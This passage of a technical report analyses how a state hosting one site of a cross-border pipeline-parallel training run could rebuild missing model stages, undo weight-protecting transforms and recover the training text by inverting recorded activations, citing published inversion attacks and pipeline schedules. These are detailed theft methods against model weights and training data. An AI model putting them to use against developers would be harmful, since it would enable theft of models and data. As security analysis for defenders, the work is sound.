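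In the 8.6-billion-parameter run, Pluralis could have assembled the whole model because its own machines worked on every stage and saved the weights. Each contributor's machine held only one stage.

### The attack test

The transforms can't protect a model if a thief can repair a mismatched set of stages with a little extra training. To measure how much training the repair takes, Long and colleagues used two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one with Meta's weights and one they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They treated every layer as a separate stage and joined layers from different transform times, so the boundaries between them no longer matched.

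The stitched models started with a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and Meta's original model scores about 19 on this text. The researchers then trained the stitched models on FineWeb and compared them with a new model of the same size. The stitched models needed at least 60% of the new model's compute to reach a perplexity of 20, and about 80% to reach 17.

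That rise supports Pluralis's case, because the stolen weights saved less as the target got harder. If the pattern continued, they would save very little when the target was frontier-model quality. But the pattern is based on only two targets and one small architecture. The result also does not meet Long's 2024 requirement that an attacker save nothing.

Long and colleagues conclude that the ratio does not fall below 0.6 even when an attacker has all the mismatched weights. Their test can't support that conclusion, because an attack that needs less compute may exist. One candidate, which they do not report trying, is to freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing bridge matrices. Activations in this model have 2,048 numbers per token, so each bridge matrix has about 4.2 million entries, compared with more than a billion weights in the whole model.

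The amount of retraining needed probably depends heavily on the number of mismatched boundaries. While tuning the attack, Long and colleagues found that a model with many mismatched boundaries learned best with weight updates as large as those usual in training from scratch, while a model with only a few learned best with the small updates usual in fine-tuning. Their published figures are for many mismatched boundaries. A model split between three countries has two boundaries, and repairing two may take far less training than 60% of a new run.

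### How a host state differs from the attacker in the test

The attacker in the test had weights for every layer, in mismatched coordinates. A state at site B would have a harder task, because it has correct weights for a third of the layers and none for the rest. But the attacker learned only by predicting the next words of a public text, and a state with matched pairs could learn much more from each token through layer-wise distillation. Long and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains on recorded activations, so the 60% figure does not estimate how much training such an attacker would need.

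The threat model covers stolen weights much better than copied traffic. In the 8.6-billion-parameter run, machines called trainers held no weights, but they relayed every activation between stages and kept a copy until the backward pass. Someone who recorded everything on one trainer would have had matched inputs and outputs for all five middle stages, for the text that trainer handled. In a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, Pluralis replaced the relay through trainers with direct messages between the machines that hold the stages.

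In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long and colleagues describe a case closer to the host state's situation, in which an attacker has many of the correct weights, keeps them fixed and trains the rest. They write the compute this takes as a fraction α of the original training compute, but they do not measure α.

A rough calculation suggests that α would be high for a state that had one stage and no useful recordings. Training a layer on one token takes three calculations of similar size: the forward pass, the activation gradient and the weight gradient. Three stages therefore take nine units of work per token. A state that keeps site B's stage fixed saves only B's weight gradient, because it must still send activations forward through B and gradients back to the replacement for A, so eight units remain. If it holds site A's stage instead, it also saves A's activation gradient, since no layers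 come before A, and seven units remain. Much larger savings would require the new layers to need fewer tokens. Holding a stage may well reduce that number, since the fixed layers already contain a good deal of what the original learned, but nobody has measured by how much.

The attacker in the test also had the right training text. Pluralis assumes that the code and data are public, but the developers of a secret international project would probably keep both private. A state without the text would have to find its own, which could make training the missing stages from text more expensive.

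The experiments were also small, and Long and colleagues simulated all the participants on one machine, so they did not study a real network or attacks that exploit the timing of messages. Pluralis's runs used a real network but are still far from the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the largest models trained over the internet use about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models trained centrally.

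### When the same input appears twice

Long and colleagues also describe a way to defeat the transforms. Suppose a participant records the activations at one boundary at time t and again at a later time t′, for the same input to the model. If the weights have changed only through transforms, then

X(t′) = X(t) T̂

where each row of X is the activation for one token and T̂ is the bridge matrix between the two times. The participant has both versions of X, so it can solve for T̂.

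In the two-number example, suppose a thief recorded the first transform turning (3, 2) into (−2, 3) and (1, 0) into (0, 1). Multiplying (1, 0) by a matrix gives the matrix's top row, so the top row of T must be (0, 1). From the other pair, 3 times (0, 1) plus 2 times the bottom row equals (−2, 3), so the bottom row is (−1, 0), and the thief has recovered T exactly.

Solving for the matrix requires at least as many independent activations as there are numbers in each activation. At the width of Llama 3 405B, that is at least 16,384 tokens, or two full training sequences. If the records contain small errors, the thief can use more tokens and apply least squares, which finds the matrix with the smallest total squared error. The excludability ratio would fall close to zero, because this calculation takes almost no compute compared with training.

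Long and colleagues answer that the same input is very unlikely to appear twice, because the data set is large and the system sends text to machines at random. An attacker who also held an earlier stage could send the same made-up activations both times, but Long and colleagues expect other machines to detect the odd messages. During training, ordinary weight updates also change the activations between the two times, so the equation holds only approximately.

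However, repeats may be more common than this answer suggests. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two sequences that open with the same words have the same activations for those words. Over thousands of sequences, common openings would recur many times. An attacker would still have to work out which records belong together, but orthogonal transforms would make this easier because they preserve each vector's length.

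### A host site that never leaves its place

Long and colleagues designed the transforms to stop participants that move from stage to stage. They do not analyse a participant that stays at one stage for months and records everything, so the argument below is inferred from their construction and is untested.

Suppose the state holds site B, in the middle of the three-site pipeline. B takes part in every transform at both of its boundaries. It receives the matrices for the boundary with A, and it generates the ones for the boundary with C. The instruction to discard them is only a line in the software, and the state controls the machines. It could keep a running product for each boundary:

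P(t) = T(1) T(2) … T(t)

The state multiplies an activation recorded at time t by the inverse of P(t) to return it to the original coordinates. In the two-number example, A sends (3, −2) after the second transform. The running product, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), is its own inverse, so multiplying by it gives back (3, 2). Orthogonal transforms act on activation gradients the same way they act on activations, so the same correction works for both.

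At a width of 16,384, the correction would take about 268 million multiplications per token, less than 0.1% of the roughly 405 billion in one forward pass through Llama 3 405B.

With orthogonal transforms and the Muon optimiser, each weight update is the same as it would be without transforms, but in different coordinates. Apart from rounding errors, the corrected log would therefore match the log B would have recorded if the developer had never used transforms. Drift would remain, because ordinary training changes what every stage computes.

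Having someone else generate the matrices would not help much, because B must replace its own matrix U with T⁻¹U and can usually calculate T from the old and new matrices. To hide T from B's operators, the developer would also have to hide B's own weights from them.

The state could keep everything from the day of the seizure onwards, but if it takes over halfway through the run, the software may already have discarded the earlier transforms. Any older recorded traffic would then fall into separate stretches, each in its own coordinates. The state could join two stretches if it found copies of B's weights saved shortly before and after the lost transform. The result would be approximate because ordinary training would also have changed the weights slightly between the two copies.

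The state cannot make the same correction at boundaries between sites it does not hold. In a pipeline with five sites, A to E, a state that holds C has the transforms for its boundaries with B and D, but not for the boundary between A and B or the one between D and E. Normally it would have no traffic from those boundaries either. If it tapped a cable that carried messages from D to E, it would get activations whose coordinates changed at every transform, perhaps every 100 training steps. It could combine records from within one interval, but could not directly combine them with records from the next.

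Even this protection might be weak. A rotation changes the orientation of a cloud of data points but preserves its shape. If the activations vary most along one direction before a transform and most along another after it, the state could guess that the transform turned the first direction into the second. By matching many directions, it might reconstruct much of the matrix without recording the same text twice. Directions with nearly equal variation would be hard to tell apart, and drift would add errors. *Unextractable Protocol Models* contains no test of this approach.

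In the three-site pipeline, a host site can record only at its own boundaries, so the transforms would not protect any of its log. They might still help if the state got its stages at different times. Suppose it copied B's weights in March, lost access to the site, and seized site C in June. Without the transforms from the months between, the two stages would not fit together, and three months of training would also have changed both.

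## The case that the training text is easier to take than the missing layers

Recovering the training text is a narrower task than rebuilding a stage. A replacement stage has to give the right output for any activation, including those from text outside the recordings, and its errors affect everything the model later writes. To recover text, the state only has to find which token produced each recorded vector, and a mistake may affect only one word.

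An activation also has far more bits than are needed to identify a token. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The activation for that token, at a width of 16,384 and two bytes per number, takes up 262,144 bits.

A secret project's training text may be valuable in itself, though it would not spare the state the cost of training. The text would also help the state rebuild site A's stage, because the tokens are that stage's input and a state at site B already records its output.

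This matters most for a middle site such as B, because site A receives the text as input and site C needs the next words as targets. A state that seized A or C might therefore get the text without inverting activations or gradients.

### Different texts give different activations

Several parts of a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output, so one might expect a deep stack of layers to lose some of the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens in models that, like GPT and Llama, predict each token from the ones before it. Let r(s; θ) be the activation at the last token of a text s, in a model with weights θ. Then for any two texts s and s′ that fit in the model's context,

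s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

This property, called injectivity, holds with probability 1 if the developer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution and trains by gradient descent for a finite number of steps.

The proof depends on the model's calculations being smooth. For two given texts, the squared distance between their activations is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different activations.

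For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and two texts give the results w + 2 and 2w + 1. The results are equal only if w = 1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't squash it into a set with no volume.

The result also holds at pipeline boundaries. The later layers compute the final activation from the boundary vectors, so two texts with identical boundary vectors would also have identical final activations.

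The theorem treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes. Rounding could in principle make the activations of two different texts equal. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions, which they defined as distances below 0.000001, among 100,000 texts (about 5 billion pairs) and found none in any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart at the middle layer and 0.62 apart at the last. The growing distance helps a state that records activations after 20 layers rather than after one.

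Injectivity guarantees that the text is recoverable in principle, but it doesn't guarantee a practical way to recover it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches how the same proof covers a model's next-token probabilities. Yet in *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered natural texts of at most 17 tokens from a model's output scores, even with all the weights. The traffic in a pipeline is much easier to invert because it includes an activation for every position in the text.

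### Searching one token at a time

Suppose the state at site B has obtained A's weights and wants to read the ferry sentence. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the first activation depends only on the first token. The state runs possible first tokens through layers 1 to 20 until "The" produces the first recorded vector. It then tries continuations of "The" until "ferry" produces the second, and repeats this for the remaining words. With 128,000 possible tokens, the five words take at most 640,000 trials. Guessing the whole sentence at once could take 128,000⁵ trials, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵.

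Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT that works this way and uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, including some made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, even with the weights rounded to four bits. The researchers prove that the search tolerates errors in a recorded vector as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

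The search is slow, taking about 550 seconds for each Llama prompt, or 55 seconds per token. At that rate, one training sequence of 8,192 tokens would take five days on one processor, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens would take about 26 million processor-years. A state could use this kind of search to read selected documents, but it would need a far faster method for the whole training set.

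The search does reveal its own mistakes. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower method on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. A correct token reproduces the recorded vector almost perfectly, while a wrong one leaves a mismatch that carries over to every later position. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger if the recovered text contained an error. A government could therefore tell which passages to trust without seeing the originals. Most of the failures were on common function words, which matter least to a reader.

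### Deep layers and long documents

A pipeline boundary may come after dozens of layers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies services in which several participants each run part of an open model. One participant knows the weights of all the earlier layers and records the activations it receives. On airline reviews, with the 80-layer Llama-65B, the attack put the right token in the right place 92.0% of the time after 20 layers, 90.5% after 40 and 88.4% after 60.

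Their method first adjusts a set of input vectors until the known layers turn them into something close to the recorded activations, while keeping them near the vectors of real tokens. It then tests about 20 candidates at each position instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Ten are the tokens closest to the adjusted vector, and ten are the most likely next words according to a smaller language model.

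Names and other key terms were harder to recover, and after 60 layers the attack got only 66% of them completely right. It reproduced most of one review word for word but gave the flight number JP650 as "pp250".

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered much longer texts. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of original tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that are correct. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they recovered a medical query of 4,112 tokens with a score of 86.9 out of 100. Mental-health queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.3. Recovering text from the last layer was harder. Short prompts to Llama 2 scored 56 there, and they recovered only 4% of the prompts exactly.

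All these attacks check a guess at the text by running it through the early layers, so they need those layers' weights from the time of the recording. A state at site B has the weights of B's stage but not A's. If an insider gave it a copy of A's stage, it could search for the text used in training steps close to when the copy was made.

### The activation inversion attack

In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) found a way around this requirement when a pipeline fine-tunes a public model, training it further on a smaller set of private text. In their scenario, the operator of one stage runs it correctly but records the activations it receives, and can infer the model's architecture from that stage's layers. They did not use attacks based on weight gradients, because those need gradients for the whole model and a single stage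 has only its own.

The attack works because fine-tuning barely changes the early layers. Dai and colleagues ran the same text through the public model and the fine-tuned one, and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 100% in the early layers and stayed above 50% in the later ones. The public model can therefore stand in for the layers the attacker lacks:

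1. The attacker runs public text through the early layers of the public model and stores each passage with its activations. Dai and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. It trains a decoder to turn the activations back into text. The decoder is a 12-layer language model that takes activations as its input instead of tokens.
3. It feeds the activations recorded during the private run into the decoder and reads off the text.

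Dai and colleagues tested the attack on GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B, which have 48, 30 and 32 layers. They split each model into six stages and gave the attacker control of the third. If the stages were equal, the attacker recorded activations a third of the way through the model, as a state at site B would in the three-site example. They made the test harder by fine-tuning for five passes over the private text, which was enough to overfit the models and push their activations further from those of the public versions.

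The table gives BLEU-4 scores, which measure how many runs of up to four words the recovered text shares with the original. Identical texts score 1.

| Private text | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Scientific papers | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Personal records | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

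The personal records were 1,000 randomly generated entries with invented names, numbers and addresses. The next table shows how often the attack recovered an item with every letter and digit in the right order, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Item | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Street address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
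| Fax number | 25% | 48% | 20% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| UUID (a 32-character identifier) | 17% | 4% | 10% |

The attack did worst on long strings that no language model could predict from context, though even there it typically got more than 80% of the characters right. Dai and colleagues recovered far less when they tried to extract the records from the fine-tuned models instead of the traffic. When prompted with other details from a person's record, GPT2-XL produced 4% of email addresses, Bloom-7B1 produced 18% and LLaMA3-8B produced none.

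Running a trained decoder also takes much less compute than a search. Training the 60-layer example model takes about three calculations per layer for each token, or 180 in all, while a 12-layer decoder of the same width takes 12. Decoding the whole training text would therefore take about 7% of the compute of the original run, plus the compute used to train the decoder.

However, the attack is sensitive to the decoder's architecture. Dai and colleagues replaced the decoder with six-layer decoders built on two other architectures, Mistral and Qwen2.5. These did well on activations from the public model, with perplexities between 1.5 and 2.9, but the attack failed on activations from the fine-tuned models. For LLaMA3-8B, a decoder with the matching architecture had perplexities of 2 to 13 on the four private data sets, while the mismatched ones had perplexities of 135 to 2,016. For Bloom-7B1,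 the highest perplexity from a mismatched decoder was above 7,000.

A host state could copy the right architecture from the stage it holds, so the mismatch should not stop it. But the mismatched decoders were almost perfect on the public model's activations, and they still failed when fine-tuning changed those activations slightly. The activations of an entirely different model would differ far more.

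### A secret model trained from scratch

Dai and colleagues' results apply to the fine-tuning of public models. Pretraining usually starts from random weights, so no public copy of A's layers exists at any point in the run. If a secret project started from an open model instead, the attack might work at first and then become less effective as training changed the early layers.

The state could train its own model with the same architecture, but the two models' activations would probably be in different coordinates, so a decoder trained on one would produce nonsense on the other.

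Even the weights of a closely related model may not be enough for a search. Dong and colleagues used the original Llama 3 weights to attack a medical model fine-tuned from Llama 3. Their F1 score on mental-health queries was 32, compared with about 91 when they had the weights of the model they were attacking. They raised the score of 32 to 43 by tuning their copy of Llama 3 to imitate the medical model's activations on about 9,500 texts.

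A state without the early layers' weights could still recover the text well if it had examples of text paired with the activations that A sends for it. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) assumes an attacker who can send its own text through the hidden layers and record the resulting activations. The paper reports that an activation depends much more on the current token than on earlier ones. If "dog" becomes "cat" mid-sentence, the activation at that word changes a great deal and the later ones change only slightly. Activations for the same token therefore form clusters, and a simple classifier can identify the token from a single vector.

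With unlimited queries, this classifier identified more than 90% of tokens in most tests, and about 200 examples of each token were enough to train it. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 25.6 million tokens, or 3,125 sequences of 8,192 tokens. But the examples must cover the vocabulary. On GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia text identified 98% of tokens in other Wikipedia text but only 61% in a question-and-answer dataset, where about a quarter of the tokens were new to it. Luo and colleagues closed most of this gap by sending random sequences that contained the missing tokens.

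Dong and colleagues found a similar dependence on subject matter when they trained a text-generating decoder on activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The decoder, trained on texts about general topics, scored 90.8 on mental-health queries and 60.4 on coding prompts.

A state at site B would probably struggle to get such examples during pretraining, because the model has no users yet and A's operators decide what text enters the pipeline. An insider at A could supply some of the text, or the developers might run known test questions through the model to measure its progress. But A's weights change at every step, so the examples would go out of date and the state would need new ones throughout the run.

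The best hint of what is possible without any pairs comes from work on text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a passage, usually for search engines. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one model into the vector space of another, without knowing the first model or having any text that both had processed. The translations kept enough information to classify the underlying documents and infer some of their attributes. If this worked on pipeline activations, a state could translate A's output into the activations of a public model and decode those. However, Jha and colleagues used finished models designed to summarise meaning, so their result is weak evidence on whether the method could recover exact words from a language model in training.

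The clusters that Luo and colleagues found suggest another route, which none of these studies tested. A state could treat the activations as a cipher in which each cluster stands for an unknown token. The largest clusters would probably stand for commas and words like "the", and the order in which clusters appear would help to identify the rest, since some words often follow others. The first position in each sequence would be the easiest place to start, because within one training step every sequence that opens with "The" gives the same first vector, apart from rounding.

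This would be harder at a deep boundary, where the clusters overlap. With one labelled example per token, Luo and colleagues matched 77% of GPT-2 activations to the right token after 2 layers, but only 11% after 30. Their full attack did better under this restriction, typically recovering more than half of the tokens. It kept only high-confidence matches, used them as new examples to train a classifier, and filled the remaining gaps with a language model. A state that had deciphered even a few thousand tokens could decipher more in the same way, provided that most of its first guesses were right.

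## Whether one site records both ends of the missing stages

A state at site B that deciphered the text would also gain matched inputs and outputs for A's stage. Layer-wise distillation requires such pairs, and the case for rebuilding the stages was based on the assumption that the state had them. Whether it does depends mostly on its site's position in the pipeline.

Activations travel only forward, so in the three-site example, site A sends h₁ to B but never receives an activation from B or C. It therefore has the input to B's stage but no outputs from the missing stages. A also has the text, which shows that "leaves" follows "The ferry" but doesn't include C's probabilities, which might have been 30% for "leaves" and 10% for "sails".

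Site B receives h₁, the output of A's stage, and sends h₂, the input to C's. It has one end of each missing stage.

Site C receives h₂ and the labels (the correct next words), which are almost the same as the text that entered A. C therefore has matched pairs for A's and B's stages combined as one 40-layer block, but not for either stage separately, because it never receives h₁. In a two-site pipeline, the last site has matched pairs for the one stage it lacks.

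| Host site | Text | Inputs to missing stages | Outputs of missing stages | Activation gradients | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two | Yes | h₁ | None | Receives g₁ | None |
| Last of two | As labels | Text | h₁ | Sends g₁ | Text and h₁ |
| First of three (A) | Yes | h₁, into B | None | Receives g₁ | None |
| Middle of three (B) | No | h₂, into C | h₁, from A | Receives g₂, sends g₁ | None |
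| Last of three (C) | As labels | Text, into A | h₂, from B | Sends g₂ | Text and h₂, for A and B as one block |

A site computes the gradients it sends from what it already has, so only the gradients it receives can give it new information. The last site, C, receives none but hardly needs them. The training software has already matched C's activations to their labels, because C needs those matches to compute the loss. C also computes the model's next-word probabilities, which a state would want when it trains the joined model.

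In the experiments on replacing layers, later layers were generally easier to replace than early ones, which favours a state at A. But the records favour a state at C, because C has matched pairs for the early layers and A has none for the later ones.

Two states that pooled their logs would be better able to train replacement stages than either alone. For example, A and C together would have h₁ and h₂ for the same tokens, which would give them matched pairs for training a replacement for B's stage.

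### How the last site gets the text

The training script *pretrain prefix lm*, on GitHub, takes a run of tokens and drops the last one to make the inputs and the first one to make the labels. The ferry sentence would be six tokens, the five words and a full stop. The inputs would be "The ferry leaves at nine", and the labels would be "ferry", "leaves", "at", "nine" and the full stop, so C's labels would lack only "The".

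Missing the first token matters even in a sequence of 8,192, because attention lets that token affect every later activation. In practice, the state would probably have that token. The blog post *【Megatron-LM源码分析(五)】* (slipegg, 2026) reproduces the data-loading code of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models. In the first and last stages, one processor in each group reads the whole sample, both tokens and labels. It then passes the tokens to the rest of its group if the stage is first, or the labels if it is last. The middle stages load nothing. In DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, the first and last stages similarly both fetch the full batch, and each keeps the half it needs.

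A developer could write a loader that sends only the labels to C, but some models need more. In multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek-V3 used, extra layers predict several future tokens at each position. NVIDIA's *Multi-Token Prediction (MTP)* describes how these layers look up tokens in the embedding, the table that the first stage uses to turn tokens into vectors. They therefore need the input tokens as well as the labels. In the code that slipegg reproduces, these layers are always in the last stage.

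Even without multi-token prediction, C may hold a piece of A's stage. Many models use the same table to turn tokens into starting vectors and final vectors into predictions, and Megatron-LM does this by default. At the width and vocabulary size of Llama 3 405B, such a table would have about 2.1 billion numbers. The first and last stages each hold a copy, and DeepSpeed keeps the copies identical by adding up their weight gradients. In a pipeline between countries, this table's weight gradient would be one that does cross the border.

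### Masks and packed documents

Labels don't always count towards the loss. For example, NVIDIA's *core.datasets.gpt_dataset* has an option to ignore the loss at the end of each document. Megatron-LM records which positions to ignore in a separate loss mask and leaves the labels intact, so C can still read the words it doesn't score. If a developer instead overwrote the ignored labels with a placeholder, C's copy of the text would have gaps, which could be large in fine-tuning data where only the model's replies count.

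Training sequences also seldom line up with document boundaries. NVIDIA's *datasets package* gives an example in which a single 1,024-token sample contains three whole documents and the first 300 tokens of a fourth. The developer can let tokens attend to earlier documents in the same sample or block this. A state that fitted a replacement for A and B under the wrong rule would be training it to produce h₂ from the wrong context. A state at C should be able to avoid this mistake, since C's own attention layers have to follow the same rule.

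Packing leaks some information to site B. In the code behind NVIDIA's *bridge.training.gpt_step*, middle stages may need information about the batch for their attention layers. With packed documents, this would include where each document starts and ends. Many documents have the same length, so lengths wouldn't identify a text, but they could help confirm a guess. The same code has an option to give every stage all the standard training data, including tokens. If a developer left it on, the middle row of the table would be wrong and B would have matched pairs for A's stage.

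B's machines probably also have the random seed that NVIDIA's loader uses to shuffle documents and samples, because every processor takes part in setting up the data set, even if it never opens the files. Anyone with the seed, the settings and the data files can work out which text the model saw at each step. If an insider supplied the files, the state could match the text to its log of h₁ and train a replacement for A's stage.

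A site at the end of the pipeline may already have the training data set on disk. NVIDIA's software normally reads the data set from disk, though it can also stream it in blocks from remote storage. If a state seized C with the full data set on its disks, it would get the text for the whole run, including text the model had not yet trained on.

Finally, DeepSpeed sends the average loss for each step from the last stage to all the others. A state at A or B would learn how well the original model was predicting text throughout the run, which would give it a target loss for its rebuilt model.

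### When a site holds several separate blocks

So far, each site has held one unbroken run of layers. Inside a data centre, developers often give each processor several separate blocks of layers to reduce idle time. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) introduced this method, called the interleaved schedule, in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*. In their example, the first of four processors holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4, and the second holds layers 3, 4, 11 and 12. Each micro-batch then goes through the processors twice.

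With p processors, m micro-batches in a step and v blocks per processor, they give the idle time, as a fraction of the time spent on useful work, as

idle fraction = (p − 1) / (v m)

With two processors and eight micro-batches, the fraction falls from 12.5% when each processor has one block to about 4.2% when each has three. The later processors can start sooner because each block takes less time.

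Each site can be treated as one large processor. Two sites, X and Y, split the 60-layer model into six blocks of ten layers and take alternate blocks. The activations that leave blocks 1 to 5 are h₁ to h₅. Each passes from one site to the other, so both sites record all five.

| Block | Holder | Input | Output | Does the other site have both ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Text | h₁ | Yes, with the labels as text |
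| 2 | Y | h₁ | h₂ | Yes |
| 3 | X | h₂ | h₃ | Yes |
| 4 | Y | h₃ | h₄ | Yes |
| 5 | X | h₄ | h₅ | Yes |
| 6 | Y | h₅ | Next-word probabilities | No, only the input |

A state at site Y has matched pairs for all three blocks it lacks, while a state at site X has them for only two of its three. If each site had held 30 consecutive layers, X would have had no matched pairs, and Y would have had them for a single 30-layer block. Three ten-layer blocks are probably easier to fit, but errors can build up at five boundaries instead of one.

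In a V-shaped schedule, each micro-batch passes down the line of processors and back up. With four blocks and two sites, X holds blocks 1 and 4 while Y holds blocks 2 and 3. X sends Y the output of block 1 (h₁) and gets back the output of block 3 (h₃), so it has both the input and the output of Y's blocks. X also has the text and the labels. Y has h₁ and h₃ but no text, which puts it in the same position as a middle site. X's host state therefore has a complete set of matched pairs for the blocks it is missing, while Y's host state has none.

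Developers adopted the V mainly to save memory. A processor must store a micro-batch's activations until the matching gradients return, and the wait is longest for the first layers and shortest for the last. In the ordinary interleaved schedule, the first processor therefore needs the most memory. *Pipeline Parallelism with Controllable Memory* (2024) describes how the V evens out memory use by giving one processor both a block with a long wait and a block with a short one. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) presents ZB-V, a V-shaped schedule that eliminates idle time with no more activation memory than 1F1B if the forward pass and the two parts of the backward pass take equal time and messages arrive quickly.

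### Pipelines that run in both directions

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) introduced another schedule, DualPipe. It feeds micro-batches into both ends of the pipeline at once, so each processor needs one block for each direction. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this requires two copies of the model's parameters.

If two sites ran such a schedule, each would hold the first half of the model for one direction and the second half for the other. Each site would then have every weight, so a state that seized either one would not need to rebuild any stages.

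With three sites, A and C would each hold the first and last stages, and B would hold two copies of the middle one, so A would lack only the middle stage. For a micro-batch that entered at C, A would receive h₂ and the labels, which contain nearly all the text. A could run that text through its own copy of the first stage to compute h₁. A state at A would therefore have matched pairs for the middle stage, even though A's traffic never included both h₁ and h₂ for the same micro-batch. C could do the same with the micro-batches that entered at A.

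DualPipe isn't essential to efficient training, since engineers can remove the two-way traffic and keep a single copy of the parameters, according to the same review. *Piper* (2026), a paper on a programmable training system, compares the schedules in current software. Megatron-LM has 1F1B and the interleaved schedule but not DualPipe. TorchTitan, another training library, has a variant called DualPipeV, which also gives processors several separate blocks.

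The first site, A, could also get both ends of the missing stages if a developer split the model's last step across sites. This step, which turns activations into probabilities over the whole vocabulary, takes a lot of memory and computation, and an ordinary pipeline runs all of it on the last processor. *Balancing Pipeline Parallelism with Vocabulary Parallelism* (2024) spreads it over every processor in the pipeline, so each one needs the activations that leave the last transformer layer. A, which already records the input to the layers it lacks, would therefore receive their output too.

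### Why slow links discourage these schedules

All of these arrangements send more messages between sites. For two data centres, Chen and colleagues count two crossings per micro-batch when each centre holds one run of layers, four in a V-shaped schedule and six in an interleaved one with two blocks per processor. In their simulations, delays hurt the interleaved schedule most. They left out bidirectional schedules because the copies of each stage would also have to exchange weight gradients between the data centres.

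The six-block example is even worse, because each micro-batch crosses the link five times in the forward pass and five times in the backward pass. At 268 megabytes per message, one Llama 3 405B sequence would need about 2.7 gigabytes of traffic instead of 0.54.

Chen and colleagues also timed several schedules on a real cluster with artificial delays. They used a model with layers the size of Llama 3 70B's, split into eight stages across two simulated data centres. The table gives seconds per micro-batch. Their own adaptive schedules reorder the work to suit the measured delays, within the same memory limits as the fixed schedules.

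| Link between data centres | 1F1B, one run each | ZB-V | Adaptive, one run each | Adaptive V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.119 |
| High latency, high bandwidth | 0.242 | 0.314 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| Low latency, low bandwidth | 0.241 | 0.315 | 0.177 | 0.250 |
| High latency, low bandwidth | 0.321 | 0.473 | 0.196 | 0.256 |

ZB-V was 22% faster than 1F1B without delays but took 47% longer on the worst link. Reordering the work helped ZB-V a lot with latency, because processors can do other work while a message is in transit. It helped much less with low bandwidth, because the extra messages queue for the same link.

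The second row is the important exception. High latency there means about 76 milliseconds per crossing, which is plausible between continents. If 16 copies of the model ran in parallel, high bandwidth would mean roughly 840 gigabits per second and low bandwidth about 105. Two governments that paid for a very fast dedicated link might therefore prefer a V, and the one that held both ends of the model would have matched pairs for all the other's layers. But the advantage is small, and it disappeared when Chen and colleagues used four data centres under the same memory limits. The adaptive V then took 0.214 seconds and the one-run schedule took 0.197.

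Latency should matter less for larger models, because each stage takes longer to compute. In a simulation of Llama 3 405B, where the forward pass through one stage took about 109 milliseconds, delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, and bandwidth remained the bottleneck. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) also treats bandwidth as the bottleneck. Its scheduler for pipelines across cloud regions uses only routes with enough bandwidth to keep the pipeline from stalling.

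DeepSeek ran its 16-stage pipeline inside one cluster of 2,048 processors, where neither problem is serious. If the sites were in different countries, a developer would more likely give each site one unbroken run of layers. A host state could then get matched pairs from its own traffic only if it held the last site.

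## What can be rebuilt from one end, and what the gradients add

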